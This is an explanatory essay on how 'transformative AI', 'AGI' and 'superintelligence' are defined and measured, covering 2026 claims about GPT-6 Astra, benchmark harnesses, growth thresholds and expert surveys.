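# Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence: what the terms mean and whether transformative AI has arrived

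## Why do people disagree about whether advanced AI has arrived?

In September 2026, two leading figures in the technology industry said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said "I do think we're there". Others disagreed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

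Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and that omission explains much of the dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, that much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people using the term for different things. They add that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

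AGI means AI with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI means AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI and superintelligence are capability thresholds, defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is an impact threshold, defined by what has changed in the world because of AI.

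### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is the part of an AI product that engineers train. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as a computer program that takes inputs and generates outputs, often created by an automatic process of learning from data. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, which gives them enough of a foundation to answer questions, write software and prove theorems.

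Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model, which by itself only responds, plus everything around it that lets it act in a loop. The model receives a goal, picks an action such as running a program or opening a web page, takes in the result and picks the next action. Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent" either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

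The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies the tools and instructions, runs the loop, and controls how much the model retains from one step to the next. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop and call the instructions "scaffolding", while others use the two words interchangeably. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

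A model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the tasks. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan the moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports Astra's results in two harnesses. The standard harness is a plain interface, the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score there was 62.7%, in a run that cost about $26,000. The other harness uses features OpenAI built to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. Astra scored 99.9% there, at a cost of about $19,000, and 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

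The technology news site TNW argued in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It granted that any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize now reports both of Astra's scores, and its staff believe that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the plain harness. They did not call Astra AGI on the basis of either score. The games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. By late November 2026, its leaderboard showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or above.

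Benchmarks of this kind measure ability. Economists look at output to measure AI's effects. Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. At 3% annual growth it doubles in a little over 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Labour productivity is output divided by the hours worked to produce it. The two measures can diverge. Building data centres adds to a country's output that year, whether or not anybody later gets more done per hour by using them.

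Both measures may also lag. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. AI may well spread faster because software reaches users over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But some lag is likely, so AI could cross a capability threshold years before it crosses an impact threshold.

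### The choices inside a definition

OpenAI has at times described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked about the conditions of the test and the tools the system may use. Anyone who defines advanced AI has to answer questions like these, openly or not. Whether advanced AI has arrived depends mostly on five choices: what to measure, whom to compare the system with, what range of tasks to include, how reliable the system must be, and what counts as the system.

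People mostly measure advanced AI by either its abilities or its effects. Sarma and colleagues add a stage between the two, widespread use. A capability can first exist inside one company, then spread to products and workplaces, and only later affect productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Some definitions combine ability and effect. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang described AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post did not mention that test. Ability can also mean either how well a system performs or how quickly it learns. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that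 needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would not meet that definition, however well it eventually performed.

Definitions vary just as much in which humans they compare AI with. Among those that Sarma and colleagues collect, one uses a typical human, another a well-educated adult, and another the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A definition could also require a system to outdo all of humanity working together, which no trial against individual volunteers would show. Seemingly minor details can also change the standard. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, which excludes those who didn't.

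The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but does nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt many kinds of task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives more weight to range and so thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago. The range of tasks expected of AGI has also narrowed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. When robots kept struggling with physical objects, researchers dropped physical tasks from their definitions, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. AGI came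 to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

People can also disagree about how often a system has to succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that gets a task right 75% of the time. Over three independent tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A mathematician with a reliable way of checking proofs needs only one success, but a customer waiting for a refund needs the agent to work every time. A definition of success also has to specify how much help the system may have. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg about asking an earlier OpenAI model to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It got the job done, but Halperin had to spend the time "babysitting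 it for three hours". Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the definition requires the system to work alone.

The answer also depends on whether the claim is about one model, a model in its harness, or everything a company has. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised it when the AGI Society wrote. The society considers the work evidence about what OpenAI can build, but says it does not show that Astra could have come up with the proof.

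### An invented example

Suppose that a company releases a system called Heron, and that everyone accepts the following facts. Heron has proved several theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Testers also give it 100 office errands, such as correcting an invoice or rescheduling a six-person meeting, with ten attempts at each. In the company's own harness, Heron finishes 85 errands at least once, but only 40 all ten times. In a plain harness, it finishes 45 at least once. Experienced office workers finish 95 errands and randomly chosen adults finish 70, and both groups' scores are the same whether the testers count errands finished at least once or all ten times. A year after the release, the world economy is growing exactly as fast as before.

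| What is measured | Compared with | Range | Reliability | Object | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Best mathematicians | Hard theorems | One proof is enough | Heron in the company's harness | Passes |
| Ability | Adult picked at random | 100 errands | One success in ten | Heron in the company's harness | Passes, 85 to 70 |
| Ability | Experienced office worker | 100 errands | One success in ten | Heron in the company's harness | Fails, 85 to 95 |
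| Ability | Adult picked at random | 100 errands | Ten successes in ten | Heron in the company's harness | Fails, 40 to 70 |
| Ability | Adult picked at random | 100 errands | One success in ten | Heron in a plain harness | Fails, 45 to 70 |
| Effect | Growth before the release | World economy | Does not apply | Heron wherever people use it | Fails |

Someone who cares about mathematics will say that Heron is already beyond human level. On errands, it beats an adult picked at random, but it fails if it is compared with an experienced office worker, if it must succeed ten times out of ten, or if the company's harness is removed. Any one of these changes is enough. Someone waiting for a new industrial revolution will say that advanced AI hasn't arrived. Suppose the company then reveals that the proofs came from a second model, which it keeps for its own research. The company can still do everything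 it could do the day before, but the theorems can no longer be credited to Heron.

These people already agree on the result of every test, so further testing would not end their argument. They would first have to agree on what their terms mean, and for some purposes they may have good reason to keep different definitions. An employer deciding whether to hand over the invoices should care about the ten-in-ten figure, while a mathematician has little reason to care about it.

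Real disputes are further complicated because the figures themselves can be in doubt. TNW, citing Fortune's comparison of archived copies, reported that OpenAI changed five numbers in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. One of them, the rate at which Astra makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed the changes to noise of a few percentage points in most evaluations.

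### Why the answer matters

The effect of wording is easiest to see in forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would take these questions to be nearly the same. Forecasting websites need written conditions for settling a question, which forces them to pick a narrower target and probably makes their forecast dates earlier. Definitions also affect policy recommendations, which varied dramatically in exercises that RAND ran in 2024 depending on how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

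OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also once made AGI a contractual trigger, even though there was no agreed way to tell when a system qualified. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Because no contract now depends on the term, OpenAI risks little by using it loosely.

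Some government strategies and policies refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that a different definition could change how they apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions. Rules can avoid this problem by not using the term. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, call for extra precautions when a model reaches a specific dangerous capability, such as in cybersecurity, whether or not the model counts as AGI.

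The general public doesn't see most of these choices because news reports leave them out. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in the plain harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW, which had published the comparison without this caveat, corrected it and noted that the improvement was still enormous.

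## What does "transformative AI" mean?

Transformative AI began as a term for deciding which causes to fund. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities and needed a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything AI might do could compare with them. He thought of the agricultural revolution, which turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers, and the industrial revolution.

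### Karnofsky's two definitions

On Karnofsky's short definition, AI is transformative if it sets off a transition that is "comparable to (or more significant than)" either of those revolutions. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a longer definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
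- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky stressed "unaided" in the scientist clause to distinguish these systems clearly from the AI of 2016. The AI only has to be able to work without human scientists; they could still take part, and he thought scientists and AI might well work faster together than AI alone.

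The date in the jobs clause fixes the list of tasks, so work invented after 2016 doesn't affect whether AI meets the clause. Its two measures can give different results, because a farm labourer and a lawyer each count as one job but earn very different wages. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a digest of economists' estimates, includes an estimate that cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy, measured by wages. If a similar share holds worldwide, AI that did only cognitive work could meet the wage measure even if most of the world's jobs were manual.

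Karnofsky wanted a term that would cover more than AGI or superintelligence. He expected that any AGI or superintelligence would meet at least the jobs clause, and so would probably be transformative. But AI could be transformative without being either, because it could change the world by outdoing people in a few domains while lacking many other human abilities. He imagined systems that analyse the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. These systems would not need feelings or consciousness.

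The wider term mattered to Karnofsky partly because AI like this could bring different benefits and risks from those of a superintelligence. It also mattered for his forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more because he saw many routes to it, some of which do not involve reproducing most of what a human brain does.

He admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the longer one would quite likely meet the short one. If AI could do most jobs for what human workers cost, but governments forbade firms to use it, it would satisfy the longer definition's jobs clause without bringing about a transition. If AI sped up research enormously, but only in partnership with human scientists, and the resulting inventions remade the world, it would meet the short definition but arguably none of the longer one's three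 clauses.

### How large a change Karnofsky meant

Most people who encountered the short definition underestimated how large a change it described. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale Open Philanthropy had in mind, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than anything associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

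The figures come from a longer study, Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*. Average life expectancy probably fluctuated between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, hovered between $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Though the list is about well-being, Muehlhauser included war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

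Muehlhauser would have liked to include happiness and the strength of social ties, but found no long-run data. The energy and military figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend in the curves, which he dated to roughly 1800–1880, and said this was "quite plausibly wrong".

"Comparable to" could refer to the amount of growth or to a change in its pace. GDP per person rose more than threefold in the nineteenth century and almost tenfold in the twentieth, so by amount of growth alone, the twentieth century was the bigger event. The industrial revolution stands out because incomes began a sustained rise after barely moving for thousands of years. Another transition of that kind would have to change the pace of growth again.

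### Change like electricity and change like the industrial revolution

Other writers have used "transformative" for much smaller changes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists meanings ranging from the effects AI already has on particular industries to Karnofsky's definition. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify these meanings by distinguishing levels of change.

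On their account, every level involves practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. Irreversible changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large the effects are).

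Their lowest level is narrowly transformative AI, which permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. They reserve the plain term "transformative AI" for AI that changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. These are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. A key sign that AI was having this effect would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI, the only level that matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions, would radically change the measures of human progress or reverse trends that people had thought permanent.

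Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI" is what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser call "transformative AI", so two people can use the same phrase for levels of change that are one level apart. The claim that AI will matter as much as electricity is large, but smaller than Karnofsky's. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what that would mean.

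The top level is the hardest to apply to a single invention. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any one technology has ever caused change on that scale. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be an exception of sorts, because its methods can produce a cluster of technologies, including language systems, computer vision and robotics.

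### Turning the comparison into a growth rate

An impact comparable to the industrial revolution is hard to forecast because people can disagree about whether it has happened. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy needed a more definite measure for the report she circulated for comment in 2020 (announced in *Draft report on AI timelines*), so she chose economic growth. In an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

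Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives her threshold as growth in gross world product (GWP) of about 20–30% a year. Davidson himself asked whether "explosive growth", defined as more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100.

The arithmetic is short. An economy that starts at size 1 and grows at a rate *g* each year has size (1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. It has doubled when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, and taking logarithms gives

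*t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3%, *t* is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.003 | World economy around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.03 | World economy around 1400 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | World economy since about 1900 |
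| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | Lower end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Davidson's line for explosive growth |

"Ten times faster" only roughly describes these thresholds. Doubling every two and a half years means growing about 32% a year, slightly above the top of Cotra's range. At 20%, the bottom of the range, the economy doubles only about six times as fast as at 3%. The range also covers quite different futures, since an economy growing at 20% for a decade ends up less than half the size of one growing at 30%.

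The factor of ten has a basis in history. In the estimates Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The last tenfold increase spans the industrial revolution, and another would take growth to 30%. That is a fair way to quantify Karnofsky's "comparable to", if the revolution's importance lay in faster growth. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly flat for thousands of years before 1500.

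Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a shorter post, illustrates what the number would mean in ordinary life. Britain and America took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about $10,000, to some 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four. Some fields might not speed up at all, as long as total growth did.

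Davidson's main argument that AI could cause this starts from a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed the population to grow, and more people produced more ideas, so growth accelerated. Around 1880 people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since 1900. If AI systems could produce and apply ideas as well as people can, more ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. For this to work, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories. Any essential task that still needed a person could slow the rest.

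There are substantial objections to this. Annual growth of 30% is far outside anything on record. Many economists attribute the industrial revolution to a one-off change in how people produced things, which gives less reason to expect a second acceleration. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that annual growth in GDP per person would average below 5% up to 2100, though they weren't asked specifically about advanced AI. He concluded that AI-driven explosive growth this century was at least 10% likely.

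### What a growth threshold leaves out

A growth rate is easier to check than a resemblance to the industrial revolution, but a growth threshold would exclude some plausible transformations. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* describes a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI fully automates work within 20 years. Growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by around 85%. At that rate the economy would double every 4.2 years. It would be strange to say that AI had not transformed it, but its growth would still be below Cotra's range, which starts at 20%.

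When Korinek reviewed Davidson's report, he first asked "growth in what?". His *Comments on GWP Growth* points out that economists defined measures such as GDP from an explicitly human-centred perspective. Such measures handle some kinds of change badly. For instance, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP misses free digital services and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

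Political change may not show up in economic growth. A government that used AI surveillance to make dissent permanently impossible might rule over an economy growing at 3%, and Karnofsky's surveillance clause is meant to cover such cases. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Transformative AI*, also mentions effects on state power and international security as well as the economy. High growth is therefore good evidence of a transformation if AI is the cause, but ordinary growth doesn't rule one out.

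### AI that automates research

In 2021, Karnofsky took a different approach in his blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, focusing on one kind of AI that he thought would be enough to transform the world. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defined it as AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

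PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky leaned toward expecting many, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors or designing manufacturing processes, and "manager" systems allocating the work. None of them would have to be an AGI, and he introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI. Together they would still restart Davidson's feedback loop, since they could research how to make more PASTA. Earlier AI could not restart the loop because people still had to supply some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly.

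PASTA resembles the 2016 scientist clause, but it doesn't require the technology that AI develops to bring about a historic transition. The AI only has to be able to do the work, so in principle somebody could test for PASTA in advance. Its consequences are a separate prediction. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later post in the series, Karnofsky says that PASTA would imply much faster growth in the world economy, "possibly 100% per year or above".

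The definition sets no minimum size for the speed-up, and the prediction depends on that size. If machines took over research from people gradually over several decades, each stage might only keep growth at its usual rate, and full automation would then arrive without an explosion.

### Could transform, is transforming, has transformed

These definitions mix three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that AI is capable enough to transform the world. A stronger claim is that AI is transforming the world, meaning that it is now driving a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The strongest is that AI has already transformed the world and the results are visible.

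Karnofsky's jobs clause concerns only what AI could do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also include "potential" in all their levels, because nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will lead to. A later Open Philanthropy report tracked the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate". A task counts if AI is good enough to do it and there is enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace, even if no worker has been replaced.

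By contrast, Karnofsky's short definition requires AI that "precipitates" a transition, so the transition has to happen. The growth rate in Cotra's definition also has to occur. Under the scientist clause, people must *eventually* credit the new technology with the transition, which could take historians decades.

Economists have drifted towards the weaker claim. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked participants in a 2025 conference on transformative AI to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He meant millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. This describes an ability, and a far greater one than Karnofsky required.

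Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal had a good reason to describe transformative AI this way. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* lists growth, innovation and the distribution of income among the topics economists should study. If AI counted as transformative only once it had raised growth tenfold, it would be pointless to ask whether transformative AI would raise growth.

Confusing the three claims leads to bad arguments on both sides. Flat productivity figures do not refute the claim that AI could transform the economy, and an impressive proof or program does not establish that it already has. The claim that a transformation is under way is probably the easiest to abuse, because almost any change that AI causes can pass for the beginning of a larger one. Anyone who makes this claim should explain why the change will continue until it reaches industrial scale.

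### Applying the term before the consequences arrive

We can call petrol flammable before anyone lights it because people have burned a great deal of petrol. "Transformative" is harder to apply in advance because we have very little experience of which abilities lead to which effects. Karnofsky counts two earlier transitions of the right size, and AI caused neither.

Cotra admitted to Filan that defining AI by its impact made the idea less concrete, though it avoided distracting arguments about whether a machine can love. For her forecast, she therefore imagined a single trained model that would bring about the transition if people ran copies of it everywhere. Her reference point was a virtual worker that could do anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believed such a worker would be enough, and somewhat more than necessary, since a model with gaps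 in its abilities might also be enough if it were superhuman in other areas.

Cotra's virtual worker is a stand-in that can be tested before the economy changes, but it relies on a theory about how the economy would respond. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economist Ben Jones on how that theory might fail. Even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments take time, regulators have to approve new products and people have to adopt them. If those delays are severe, the virtual worker could exist for years while growth stayed far below 20%.

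Cotra's test also depends on a starting point, because she asked what would happen if somebody dropped the model into the world as it was around 2020. Real systems arrive one after another, and each adds something to an economy that already uses the last. A series of models could therefore transform the world even if none of them did much compared with its predecessor. Cotra also thought that a group of specialised systems might transform the world before a single general one did.

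Calling an AI system transformative before its effects arrive is therefore a forecast. The forecast may be well supported, and it may come true long before the statistics show it, since Muehlhauser allows that developments in AI could "lock in" an impact that is still mostly in the future. But it can also be wrong about the system's effects on the economy or politics, even if it is right about the system's capabilities. Open Philanthropy accepted that risk because it wanted to reduce the dangers of the transition, and most of its chances to do so would have passed by the time the question could be settled from growth figures.

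## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and how has it been measured?

When Karnofsky looked for a broader term in 2016, "artificial general intelligence" was almost twenty years old and had been coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) credits this as the original use, but hardly anybody noticed it at the time.

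In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that this was too provocative because narrow AI, built for one kind of task, is also real AI in its own way. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel wrote in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he "didn't love it tremendously", but the alternatives seemed worse. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

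*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's description of AGI, which requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. The description includes no comparison with people and no threshold for what counts as AGI. The comparison with people comes from a simpler definition that Legg and Goertzel also popularised, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

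### Strong AI and high-level machine intelligence

Many people use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, but in 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. AGI concerns only what a system can do. A machine could therefore do every office job without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Conversely, a machine with the mind of a mouse would prove strong AI possible but fall far short of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it.

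"High-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of experts. It usually means AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, but the wording varies. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when people could build machines that would carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

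The median answers were the dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. For both questions, the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Such a requirement would explain some of the gap, but without it, the gap seems to come mostly from what people pictured. Perhaps "every task" made them think of tasks AI was already getting better at, while "any occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers.

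The forecasts were also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The 2023 answers are now too old to be much use as forecasts.

### Outperforming people at valuable work

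Probably the most influential definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs constant steering doesn't meet this definition. Neither does one that only matches humans, although Sarma and colleagues, whose definition is similar, accept work "at or above human level". Because the charter says "most", a system can qualify even if humans still do some economically valuable work better.

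Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how a system works inside and suggests a measure, economic value. But they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear monetary value, and that creating economic value seems to require deployment as well as ability.

The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that it did not have physical work in mind. But the standard is much higher if physical work counts. Suppose that "most" means more than half, measured by wages, and that cognitive work earns about 60% of wages, as in the estimate quoted earlier. A system that does only cognitive work would then have to outperform people at more than about 83% of that work (50/60) if physical work counts, compared with just over half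 if it doesn't.

The standard also changes as AI improves. Once machines can do a task for almost nothing, people pay little for it, so it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the work people still do better makes up a larger share. A system could therefore take over one profession after another and still not do "most" of the work that is valuable at the time. The charter sets no date for judging which work is valuable. Karnofsky's jobs clause avoids this problem by fixing its list of jobs as of 2016.

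Some people have proposed simpler tests based on money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that narrow technologies can also make billions, as the iPhone has, without being generally intelligent.

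### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it was a mistake to treat AGI as a single endpoint. They modelled their scheme on the levels of automation used for self-driving cars. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks they can do at that standard. The examples in this table are theirs, from 2023.

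| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
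| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None; this would be superintelligence |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so it can perform well above that level on some tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

The percentiles are more demanding than they look because they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI therefore has to translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer, and so on across most cognitive tasks, which probably no human could do.

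Usefully, the scheme can place conflicting views of AGI at different levels. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already AGI in 2023. They think Competent AGI best matches many older definitions, including Legg's, and that the OpenAI charter's definition is closer to Virtuoso AGI.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A very capable system might be given little autonomy for safety or other reasons. The OpenAI charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI.

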